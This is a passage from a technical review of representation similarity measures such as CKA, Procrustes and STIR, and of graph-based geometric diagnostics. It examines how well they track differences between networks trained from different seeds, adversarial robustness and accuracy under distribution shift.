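Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*) traced this component to a small group of images. Most CIFAR-10 images had small values on it, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one copy of a 164-layer ResNet, the extreme images had blue backgrounds, and in another copy they had white ones. A solid blue image strongly activated the first copy but a solid white one did not, and the reverse was true of the second copy. Excluding the most extreme 10% of images from the analysis removed the block structure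 in all three runs tested, and in one run excluding 1% was enough.

Nguyen and colleagues also penalized networks during training whenever the first principal component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy and made separately trained copies more alike. Much of the disagreement between the original copies was therefore unnecessary for good classification, although they caution that changing training this way can have other effects.

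Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far a few inputs can move the score. Take a centered representation X and make a copy in which a fraction ρ of the rows stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / s) · √PR

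where m is the mean of the rows that stay, s is the average squared length of all the rows of X, and PR is the participation ratio. The participation ratio measures how many directions carry the variance. If λ stands for the variance along each principal component, it is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals 1 if one component has all the variance and k if k components share it equally.

After centering, moving every row but one is equivalent to moving that one row the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, moving one point of average squared length farther and farther away lowers CKA towards 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same arrangement.

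Such a change need not alter the network's behavior. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also show that two linearly separable groups can move apart without limit while the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. In experiments, they also raised or lowered CKA without substantially changing the networks' behavior. A low CKA between networks trained from two seeds therefore does not by itself show that they work differently.

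Linear CKA compares the predictions of linear readouts trained on two networks. Let z contain one random target per input, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. With a very strong penalty on large weights, a linear readout of the first network's activations X has weights proportional to Xᵀz, so its predictions are proportional to XXᵀz. The second network's predictions are proportional to YYᵀz. Averaged over random targets, the dot product of the two sets of predictions is ‖YᵀX‖², and their squared lengths are ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖². Dividing the average dot product by the square root of the product of the average squared lengths gives linear CKA.

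A high CKA means that heavily penalised readouts from the two networks would make similar predictions on average over arbitrary tasks. This partly answers Davari and colleagues' objection. An outlier may not affect an old classifier, but it would change a new, heavily penalised readout by dominating its weights.

### Too few inputs for the number of columns

Standard CKA can also be high for two matrices of unrelated noise. The diagonal of a Gram matrix contains the dot product of each input's row with itself, which is positive whatever the network has learned. When the matrices have many more columns than rows, the dot products between different rows of noise are small by comparison. Both Gram matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so they resemble each other.

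Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show the problem in random matrices and brain recordings. They cite an approximation for the biased CKA of unrelated noise, which simplifies to P/(P + N + 1) when both matrices have N rows and P columns. With 1,000 images as rows, it gives 0.39 for layers of 640 columns and 0.94 for layers of 16,384. Real activations usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions than there are columns, so the inflation is smaller, but it still differs between layers. An early convolutional layer with many activations could look more stable across seeds than a narrow late layer for this reason alone.

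Debiased CKA removes the contribution of the diagonal and gives unrelated matrices a score close to zero. Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one matrix, which destroys the correspondence between inputs. With their brain data, shuffling hardly changed standard CKA, so most of the apparent agreement was unrelated to the images. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator in their work on block structure. Mehrer and colleagues' score also avoids this bias because it uses only distances between different inputs. The decline they found in deeper layers must therefore have another cause.

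When a study records only some of the units, the score needs a further correction, which *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment* (2025) provides. This correction matters more for brains than for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit.

The choice of inputs also affects measured similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between pretrained vision models on 1,000 to 40,000 ImageNet images. Linear CKA settled at about 10,000 images. A version whose kernel counts only close neighbours as similar needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were used. Comparing networks trained from different seeds therefore takes more inputs when the measure focuses on fine detail rather than broad contrasts.

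### Whether the distances track robustness

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) provides the most direct test of whether differences between retrained networks matter. It begins by comparing retrained copies of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into activations over a series of layers. Projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own network, whereas CKA placed it closer to the other copy's layer 7 than to layer 4 or 10 in its own network.

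CKA did badly in a test where principal components were deleted from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. A deletion counted as detectable once it produced a larger measured distance than a change of seed did. CKA reached this threshold only when 97% of the components were gone, by which point the accuracy of a probe classifying film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. CKA is probably less sensitive because it gives little weight to low-variance components.

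For the main tests, Ding and colleagues collected many representations and measured an accuracy for each. They used the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, computed every other representation's distance from it, and calculated the Spearman correlation between distance and loss of accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that representations further from the reference always lost more accuracy.

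| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed only | OOD, misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
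| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | OOD, antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | OOD, numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed only | OOD, CIFAR-10-C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

There are no CCA results for the ResNets because those tests used fewer images than columns.

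The high correlations in the probe tests are weak evidence that a measure captures differences between seeds. Probe accuracy depends strongly on the layer and on how many components remain, and only weakly on the seed, so a measure could correlate well with it by tracking depth or deletion alone. Only the OOD tests isolate the effect of randomness in training.

The best OOD result came from 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, each with a different seed, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The OOD test used pairs with misleading word overlap, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge". The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from ordinary sentences alone correlated with the loss of accuracy at about 0.5 on average over the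 layers. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of measure. For CKA, the correlation was 0.66 in layer 7 but only 0.19 in the last layer.

Ding and colleagues conclude that these measures can detect OOD differences without OOD data. Computing the distances doesn't require OOD data, but the whole procedure does, because they chose the reference model by its OOD accuracy. Someone with 100 new models and no OOD labels would not know which one to use as the reference.

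The correlation between distance and loss of accuracy nearly disappeared when the whole network was retrained. One hundred ResNet-14 networks trained from scratch had an average clean accuracy of 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but their accuracy on corrupted images varied noticeably. Averaged over 14 layers and 19 corruptions, the correlation was 0.06 for both Procrustes distance and CKA. For Procrustes distance, it ranged from −0.23 for changes in contrast to 0.17 for one kind of noise. With 100 networks, unrelated quantities would give correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases, so these results are close to what chance would produce.

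Ding and colleagues suggest that the harder tests may have failed because OOD accuracy varied less in them than in the test with misleading word overlap, or because it is hard to account for randomness from pretraining and fine-tuning together. Another possibility is that models with the same starting weights differ only in what fine-tuning changed, whereas networks trained from scratch also differ in many ways that don't affect robustness, such as a preference for blue or white backgrounds. Distances between fully retrained networks would then include too much irrelevant variation to help predict OOD accuracy.

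A difference in accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour. Two networks may each classify 75% of foggy images correctly but fail on different ones, and a distance that detected this would get no credit for it in Ding and colleagues' tests. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for similarity measures, instead compares the networks' output probabilities, and also uses groups of models designed to be alike or different. This is a better test of whether the measures detect real differences in behaviour, but it does not show whether they can identify the more robust network.

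## Stability when the inputs are perturbed

When only the inputs change, we can pair each input's clean row with its perturbed row without aligning neurons. We write f(x) for the embedding of an input x, which is its row at a chosen layer, and δ for the change to the input. Three measurements are useful.

Relative displacement is how far the embedding moves per unit of input change:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

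If changing an image's pixels by a distance of 0.2 moves its embedding by 0.6, the ratio of embedding distance to pixel distance is 3 for that image and that change.

The local Lipschitz constant at x is the largest possible ratio of the change in the representation to the change in the input, for input changes up to a chosen size. The usual definition compares every pair of points in the neighbourhood, but fixing one of them at x is enough here. Any ratio we measure is a lower bound on the constant, since a worse change may exist. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, we can get an upper bound by multiplying the maximum stretch factors of the layers' weights, because a ReLU never moves two values further apart. This bound is usually far too high, since the directions that one layer stretches most are seldom the ones that the next layer stretches most.

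The third measurement is the Spearman correlation between the RDMs of the clean and perturbed inputs. It does not capture how far the rows themselves have moved. CKA between the clean and perturbed representations serves a similar purpose and is more common in published experiments.

Raw displacement is hard to compare between networks. Multiplying a network's embeddings by 10 and dividing its classifier's weights by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes every displacement ten times as large. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) therefore defines normalized displacement as the mean displacement divided by the median distance between the network's clean embeddings. It also measures neighbour recovery, the share of perturbed inputs whose own clean embedding is among the ten clean embeddings nearest to the perturbed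 one.

### How far an embedding can safely move

Suppose a linear classifier gives an embedding z the score s = w·z + b, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. When z moves by Δ, the score changes by w·Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖w‖·‖Δ‖. The score cannot change sign while that product is smaller than |s|, so the prediction is safe whenever

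‖Δ‖ < |s| / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the distance from z to the decision boundary, called the margin. If the score is 3 and the weight vector has norm 2, the margin is 3/2 = 1.5, so moving z by less than 1.5 in any direction doesn't change the answer. Moving it exactly 1.5 straight towards the boundary brings the score to 0, and moving it further in that direction changes the answer.

With ten classes, the top class must still score higher than each of the other nine for the prediction to stay the same. The same condition applies to each of these nine comparisons, using the difference between the two classes' scores and the difference between their weight vectors.

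If the Lipschitz constant is at most 5 around x, an input change shorter than 1.5/5 = 0.3 moves the embedding by less than 1.5, so it cannot change the answer. Hazratian and Zia reason similarly when they treat the curvature of a graph of neighbouring embeddings as a sign of local stability, though they offer this connection as intuition, not proof.

The condition guarantees that short movements don't change the predicted class, but long ones may not change it either. If w = (2, 0) and b = 0, the embedding (1.5, 0) has a score of 3. Moving it by 100 along the second coordinate, parallel to the boundary, leaves the score at 3. Moving it by only 2 along the first coordinate, to (−0.5, 0), lowers the score to −1 and changes the predicted class.

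Movements parallel to the boundary can also greatly change the RDM without affecting any prediction. For example, if three cats lie at (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), and a perturbation swaps the second and third, the three pairwise distances change from 1, 3, 2 to 3, 1, 2. The rank correlation between the old and new distances is −1, the lowest possible value, even though all three cats still score 3.

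Suppose we add three trucks at (−1.5, 0), (−1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 3), and the perturbation instead moves all six embeddings by (−2, 0). Shifting every embedding equally does not affect the Euclidean distances or CKA, so the RDM correlation and CKA are both 1. But the cats now score −1, so the classifier labels all six inputs "truck" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A stable RDM is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robust predictions. It is better evidence that a newly fitted classifier could work, since one fitted to the shifted embeddings would separate the cats from the trucks perfectly.

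### Attacks and corruptions

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the input that an attacker chooses, within a size limit ε, to make the network fail. The attacker typically computes how the network's loss depends on each pixel and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. An ℓ₂ limit caps the Euclidean length of δ, and an ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel. Common corruptions such as fog and blur do not depend on the network.

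Random noise can make a network look much less sensitive than it is. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If a network responds to only one direction of change in that space, a random change will typically have only about 1/55 of its length in that direction, while an attack can put all of its length there. Corruptions, on the other hand, are often far larger than attacks. Attacks on CIFAR-10 often have an ℓ₂ limit of 1, but raising every pixel by a tenth of its range is a change of length 5.5, so a guarantee up to length 1 doesn't cover the brighter picture.

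Fog also changes every photograph in much the same way, so it is more likely to shift all the embeddings together, as in the truck example. An attack usually pushes each embedding towards a nearby boundary.

Adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions can have similar names, which makes them easy to confuse. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) includes attacks based on snow and JPEG compression. In these attacks, the snow or compression pattern is chosen to fool the network, so the results are not evidence about the ordinary snow and JPEG images in CIFAR-10-C.

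Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks. It looks for weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where f_θ is now the whole network, including its classifier, and y is the correct label. In practice, each training step attacks the current images and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked versions correctly. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) proposed using this kind of training to control which features a network learns, and later experiments examined the geometry that it produces. In what follows, a "robust" network is one trained in this way, and "standard" means trained on clean images only.

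### Clean and attacked images in one network

Cianfarani and colleagues used linear CKA to compare each layer's representations of clean images with its representations of the same images under attack. They tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, and ResNets on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. CKA stayed high throughout the robust networks. In the standard networks, it was high in the early layers (up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets) but fell to near zero by the last layer.

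The attack hardly changes the pixels, so high similarity in early layers is expected, and the later fall shows that the network amplifies a small difference. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) cites Davari and colleagues' finding that early layers can have high CKA even in networks that behave very differently, which is a reason to interpret the early similarity cautiously.

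High CKA in the later layers doesn't guarantee robust predictions either. The robust CIFAR-10 network in the study classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked ones, even though its representations of the two sets were almost the same as measured by CKA. The standard network did much worse, falling from 94.9% to 0%. A small movement across a decision boundary can change a prediction while hardly affecting the large contrasts that dominate CKA.

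Robust training also removed the block structure that Nguyen and colleagues had found in large networks, and made distant layers more alike. Cianfarani and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers had become less specialised. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) examines contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. It reports that here too, robust training made distant layers more alike and kept the representations of attacked images close to those of clean ones.

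Ismalej and colleagues measured how individual embeddings moved in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and learned from 1,000 images. Three networks had standard training, and the other 45 covered every combination of three kinds of attack, five limits and three seeds. Every attack took a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε. The attack that the study labels ℓ∞ scales the gradient so that the most sensitive pixel changes by ε and the others change less. Both change each pixel by at most ε, but at the largest limit the average length of the perturbation was 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for the ℓ∞ attack. The third attack had an ℓ₂ limit.

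The paper's main claim is that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometric stability. Networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy to the attack they had trained on, yet their embeddings moved furthest on average over all three attacks. But this comparison sets accuracy under one attack against movement under several. When every network is attacked with FGSM, the disagreement disappears. The table gives the results at the largest perturbation limit. Its displacements come from a three-dimensional map of the 64 coordinates, made with the visualisation method M-PHATE.

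| Training | Normalized displacement under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy lost to the attack used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.414 | 3.8% | – |
| Against the ℓ∞ attack | 0.300 | 19.2% | 17.3 points |
| Against FGSM | 0.206 | 53.3% | 32.6 points |

The networks whose embeddings moved less under FGSM were also more accurate under it. The order reverses only in the last column, because the ℓ∞ attack was much weaker. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty and that the rankings can agree under a common attack.

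The measures also agree when each network is tested on the attack it was trained against. At the second-largest limit, the networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost 8.9 points of accuracy and had a normalized displacement of 0.072, computed from all 64 coordinates. Those trained against FGSM lost 18.6 points and had a displacement of 0.145. Dividing each displacement by the average length of the attack reverses the order, giving 0.22 per unit of input change for the ℓ∞ group and 0.11 for the FGSM group. The ℓ∞ group was about twice as sensitive, but looked more stable because it faced a weaker attack.

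An embedding may need to move only a little for the network to mislabel the image. At the same limit, FGSM reduced the standard networks' accuracy from 89% to 30%. Neighbour recovery, the share of attacked images whose clean version was still among the ten nearest clean embeddings, was 87% when all 64 coordinates were used. So at least 57% of the images stayed near their clean versions but were still mislabelled. In the three-dimensional map, recovery averaged only 55% across the three attacks, even for the networks trained against the ℓ∞ attack, so much of the disruption visible there probably comes from the map itself.

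All of these figures come from very small networks and weak attacks, and may not hold for larger ones.

### Which changes two networks ignore

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the embedding stays the same. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a test of whether two networks share the same invariances. For each photograph, they started from random pixels and adjusted them until a reference network's embedding of the rebuilt image nearly matched its embedding of the photograph. The rebuilt image may still look nothing like the photograph. They then gave the photographs and the rebuilt images to a second network and computed linear CKA between its representations of the two sets. This score, called STIR, is high if the second network also represents the two sets similarly.

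The test was applied to pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using 1,000 images, and the results were averaged over five runs. The robust networks had been trained against attacks with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 1.

| Reference network | Tested network | CKA, ordinary images | STIR | Same answer on rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
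| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |

The ranges cover both choices of reference network. On ordinary photographs, the two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones, but the standard pair shares far fewer invariances. When the reference network was standard and the tested network was robust, the two gave the same answer on only 14% of the rebuilt images, close to the 10% expected by chance.

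Because the rebuilt images start as random pixels, these differences concern inputs unlike anything in the training data and don't show how well either network would perform on foggy images. The high score for robust pairs is also an average, so it doesn't guarantee a high score for every set of rebuilt images. When the search for rebuilt images was also designed to push the second network's embeddings away from those of the original images, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair.

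Networks with similar robust accuracy do not necessarily ignore the same changes to their inputs. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART. The networks had similar accuracy on clean and attacked images, but the shared-invariance scores between methods were mostly around 0.5. Nanda and colleagues describe invariance of the representation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Calling it necessary is too strong, because an embedding can move a long way parallel to the decision boundary without changing the prediction.

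*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) independently introduced nearly the same test, but started from a photograph of a different class instead of random pixels. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, explains the reason with two imaginary networks, one that recognises cats by their ears and one that recognises them by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so CKA rates the networks as similar. But if we alter a picture of a toucan until the second network represents it as a cat, the toucan should gain a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, and the first network will not respond.

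Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on rebuilt images. It rose as the networks became more robust, which led to the hypothesis that robust networks converge on similar representations whatever their architecture. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) found the same trend with a version of CKA designed to detect small-scale structure.

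Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested how far this convergence extends. They compared networks trained on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10, with ℓ₂ perturbation limits from 0 to 3 (or 1 for CIFAR-10). They measured similarity using CKA, Procrustes distance, the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours, and a measure of topological differences. On the full ImageNet, more robust networks were more similar by all four measures. On the other two datasets, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness when the networks processed ordinary images. The trend on rebuilt images was consistent across all three datasets.

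The convergence on ImageNet therefore also appears with similarity measures other than CKA, but it depends on the data. The rebuilt images also provide stronger evidence than the ordinary ones that robust networks use similar features.

### The classifier's share

Klabunde and colleagues found that more robust networks agreed less often about the class of a clean image, even though their representations were more similar. This may be partly because robust networks are less accurate on clean images, and two networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree.

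They then separated the ImageNet images on which the most robust networks agreed from those on which the networks disagreed. According to CKA, Procrustes distance and the topological measure, the representations were more similar for the second group. Neighbour overlap was lower for that group, but by less than one neighbour in ten. One explanation is that these images lie close to a decision boundary, where two networks can give different answers to nearly identical embeddings.

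Klabunde and colleagues tested the classifier's role by replacing the final layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new linear probe and training only the probe. The probes were less accurate than the original classifiers, which should normally reduce agreement, but their predictions agreed more often, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the final layers, not the representations beneath them. The probes were also somewhat less robust than the original classifiers, although the representations had not changed.

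Balogh and Jelasity found a larger effect of the same kind by joining networks together. They took the early layers of one ResNet-18 and the later layers of another, froze both, and trained only an affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) between them. Joining robust and standard networks preserved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at every position they tried, but it often lost robustness. When the early layers were standard and the later ones robust, robustness vanished if the join was more than a few layers in. When the early layers were robust and the later ones standard, it remained only if the join was near the output.

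Balogh and Jelasity also joined a robust network to itself through an affine layer. The layer could have left the network unchanged, but training it on clean images raised clean accuracy at almost every position and significantly reduced accuracy under attack. The early layers still produced the same embeddings, displacements and RDMs, but the layers after them were less robust to the attack. When they trained the affine layer on attacked images instead, they could join two different robust networks and keep both kinds of accuracy.

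## Predicting accuracy under distribution shift from clean data

Measuring how far embeddings move requires perturbed inputs, and comparing retrained copies requires more than one network. Before deployment, an engineer may have only one network and its clean data, with no sample of the conditions it will be used in. A geometric measure computed from clean data alone would be valuable if it could predict which networks or stages of training will keep their accuracy when the data change. Existing tests of this idea use different measures, networks and outcomes, and their results differ.

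### Graphs of neighbouring embeddings

The most direct attempt is Hazratian and Zia's TorRicc, which turns the embeddings of each class into a graph and summarises the graph in two numbers.

1. Pass labelled clean images through the network, take the embeddings at one layer, and rescale each to length 1.
2. Within each class, join two images by an edge if each is among the k nearest neighbours of the other.
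3. Give the edge between images i and j the weight exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / (σ_i σ_j)), where z_i is the embedding of image i and σ_i is its distance to its kth neighbour.
4. Compute the log-determinant and the mean curvature of each class's graph, and average both over the classes.

The σ terms adjust the weights to local density. If two embeddings are 0.3 apart and σ is 0.5 for both, the weight is exp(−0.09/0.25), or about 0.70. In a denser region, where σ is 0.3 for both, the same distance gives a weight of about 0.37.

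The log-determinant comes from the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix with 1 in every diagonal position and −w_ij/√(d_i d_j) in row i and column j elsewhere. Here w_ij is the weight of the edge between images i and j (0 if there is none), and d_i is the total weight of the edges at image i. The matrix has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph. Hazratian and Zia add up the logarithms of the other eigenvalues and call the sum a "torsion proxy", after a related quantity in geometry.

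Suppose three images are joined in a triangle with edges of weight 1. Every off-diagonal entry of the normalized Laplacian is −1/2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The log-determinant, taken over the nonzero eigenvalues, is log(1.5 × 1.5) = log 2.25, or about 0.81. Removing one edge leaves a path, whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2, and the log-determinant falls to log 2, or about 0.69.

Hazratian and Zia interpret a high value as a sign of a tangled class with many alternative routes between images. They appeal to a classical theorem about spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect every point without forming a loop. The triangle has three, since we can drop any one edge, and the path has one. But the exponential of the log-determinant is not proportional to the number of trees, as they state. For the normalized Laplacian of a connected graph, it equals

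number of trees × (sum of the d_i) / (product of the d_i)

which gives 3 × 6/8 = 2.25 for the triangle and 1 × 4/2 = 2 for the path. The triangle has three times as many trees, but its determinant is only 12.5% larger.

A class can also get a high value when its graph splits into disconnected pieces. Four images joined in two separate pairs have eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and a log-determinant of 1.39, while the same four images with every possible edge have a log-determinant of 0.86. In the paper's own survey of settings, the second-smallest eigenvalue is zero to within rounding error throughout, so the class graphs were disconnected.

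A more serious problem with that survey is that the log-determinants listed in the paper cannot come from the paper's formula. With n images in c pieces, at most n − c eigenvalues are nonzero, and they add up to at most n. Their product is largest when they are all equal, and even then its logarithm, the log-determinant, is less than c. The paper lists log-determinants of 498.7 for k = 10 and 1,002.2 for k = 15. It also lists the heat trace, the sum of exp(−tλ) over the eigenvalues λ, to which each piece contributes at least 1 because it has a zero eigenvalue. At t = 0.1 the heat traces are about 248 and 245, so the graphs cannot have had more pieces than that. If the same code produced the main results, those results concern some other property of the graphs.

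The second number, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, measures how much two neighbouring images share the same surroundings. For an edge between u and v, spread one unit of mass over the neighbours of u in proportion to the edge weights, and do the same for v. Let W₁ be the least average distance over which we have to move the first arrangement to turn it into the second. With d(u, v) as the graph distance between u and v, the curvature is

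κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁ / d(u, v)

In a triangle with corners A, B and C, the mass of A lies half on B and half on C, and the mass of B lies half on A and half on C. The half on C can stay and the other half moves one step, so W₁ is 0.5 and the curvature of the edge A–B is 0.5. In the path A–B–C, all the mass of A lies on B, while the mass of B lies half on A and half on C. All the mass has to move one step, so W₁ is 1 and the curvature of A–B is 0. An edge that is the only bridge between two groups has negative curvature. If such an edge joins u and v, and each has two other neighbours with no further links, its curvature is −2/3.

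Hazratian and Zia expect a robust network to have a low log-determinant and a high curvature. The curvature should be high because a small disturbance would then leave an image among its old neighbours, in line with the margin argument. To combine the two numbers, they standardise each over the checkpoints of a training run (subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation) and define

GeoScore = z(log-determinant) − z(curvature)

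where lower is meant to be better. The small graphs show that the two parts can cancel. The triangle has both the higher log-determinant and the higher curvature, so if the triangle and the path were the only two checkpoints, both would have a GeoScore of exactly 0. Because of the standardisation, GeoScore can rank checkpoints within one run but cannot compare unrelated networks.

### Checkpoints of one training run

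To test these measures, Hazratian and Zia trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved checkpoints, or copies of the network, at successive points in training. They computed every measure from clean embeddings. They then measured each checkpoint's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two later collections of photographs of the same ten categories. Finally, they calculated Spearman correlations between the measures and accuracy across the checkpoints. Their main comparison also includes several older measures.

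| Measure | What it summarises | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy | How far a few directions dominate the embeddings | +0.93 |
| Feature norm | The length of the embeddings | −0.91 |
| Log-determinant | All nonzero eigenvalues of the class graphs | −0.88 |
| Heat trace | The same eigenvalues, with most weight on the small ones | +0.84 |
| Cluster lifetimes | How far apart the points of a class lie before they merge into one cluster | −0.70 |
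| Curvature | Overlap between the surroundings of neighbouring images | +0.68 |
| CKA | Similarity to a second representation | +0.11 |

Two simpler statistics correlate more strongly with OOD accuracy than either of the new ones. Feature norm needs no graph, neighbours or class labels. The differences between 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 are too small to establish a ranking, but they give no reason to build graphs. The paper concludes that its measures capture structure "not reflected by standard similarity or norm-based measures", although its own comparison contradicts this for the norm. The result for CKA is hard to interpret because the paper does not identify the second representation used in the comparison.

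A larger problem is that the checkpoints are all successive stages of training. As a network trains, it usually becomes more accurate on both clean and shifted images, its embeddings change length, and embeddings of the same class move closer together. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. For example, the epoch number, which counts passes through the training data, would have a Spearman correlation of 1 with OOD accuracy if accuracy rose at every checkpoint, even though it doesn't diagnose robustness.

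Clean accuracy would be the obvious check, but Hazratian and Zia don't include it as a competing predictor or as a control. They describe their method as label-free because it needs no labels for the shifted data. It does need labels for the clean data, to sort the images into classes, so computing clean accuracy would require no additional labels.

The correlation of −0.88 between the log-determinant and OOD accuracy does not show whether the log-determinant adds much to clean accuracy as a predictor. That depends on how strongly clean accuracy correlates with each of them, and the paper reports neither correlation. Suppose that clean and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.95 across the checkpoints. If the log-determinant correlates with clean accuracy at −0.90, its partial correlation with OOD accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is −0.18. If it correlates with clean accuracy at −0.80, the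 partial correlation is −0.64.

The significance tests don't help decide between these possibilities. They treat checkpoints as independent observations, although each network is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The paper never states the number of checkpoints, and the p-values in the main comparison correspond to different numbers: about 20 for curvature, about 45 for the log-determinant, and about 130 for CKA.

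Hazratian and Zia ran other controls, in which they shuffled the class labels, shuffled the features, and rewired the graphs so that each image kept its number of edges but not its neighbours. The correlations of the log-determinant and curvature with OOD accuracy collapsed or changed sign. Rotating the embeddings or randomly projecting them onto fewer dimensions mostly preserved the correlations, as expected for measures built from distances. These controls are good evidence that the measures depend on which images lie near one another, and that the number of edges alone does not explain the result. They cannot rule out a shared training trend, because the arrangement of neighbours may reflect how far training has progressed, and shuffling would destroy that information too.

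Both correlations also grew stronger as corruption severity increased from 1 to 5. The proposed explanation is that mild corruption leaves most checkpoints with similar class structure, so there is little to predict, while severe corruption reveals which ones are weaker. That may be right, but severe corruption might also spread the checkpoints' accuracies further apart, which would make almost any measure that follows training look more predictive.

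### Choosing a checkpoint

Hazratian and Zia also used the measures to choose a checkpoint without OOD labels. They did this for the CIFAR shifts and for Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of small, corrupted photographs whose categories differ from CIFAR's.

| Rule for choosing | CIFAR: epoch | CIFAR: OOD accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet-C: epoch | Tiny-ImageNet-C: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in hindsight | 199 | 89.75% | 40 | 33.01% |
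| Log-determinant | 199 | 89.75% | 20 | 32.49% |
| Curvature | 60 | 71.25% | 60 | 32.46% |
| GeoScore | 160 | 86.25% | 60 | 32.46% |

On the CIFAR shifts, choosing the checkpoint by log-determinant gave the best result, but that checkpoint was the last one, so keeping the final network would have worked equally well. Compared with keeping the final network, choosing by the combined score lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and choosing by curvature alone lowered it by 18.5. Accuracy in the CIFAR columns also rises with training, from 71.25% at epoch 60 to 86.25% at epoch 160 and 89.75% at epoch 199, and the correlations are not adjusted for this trend.

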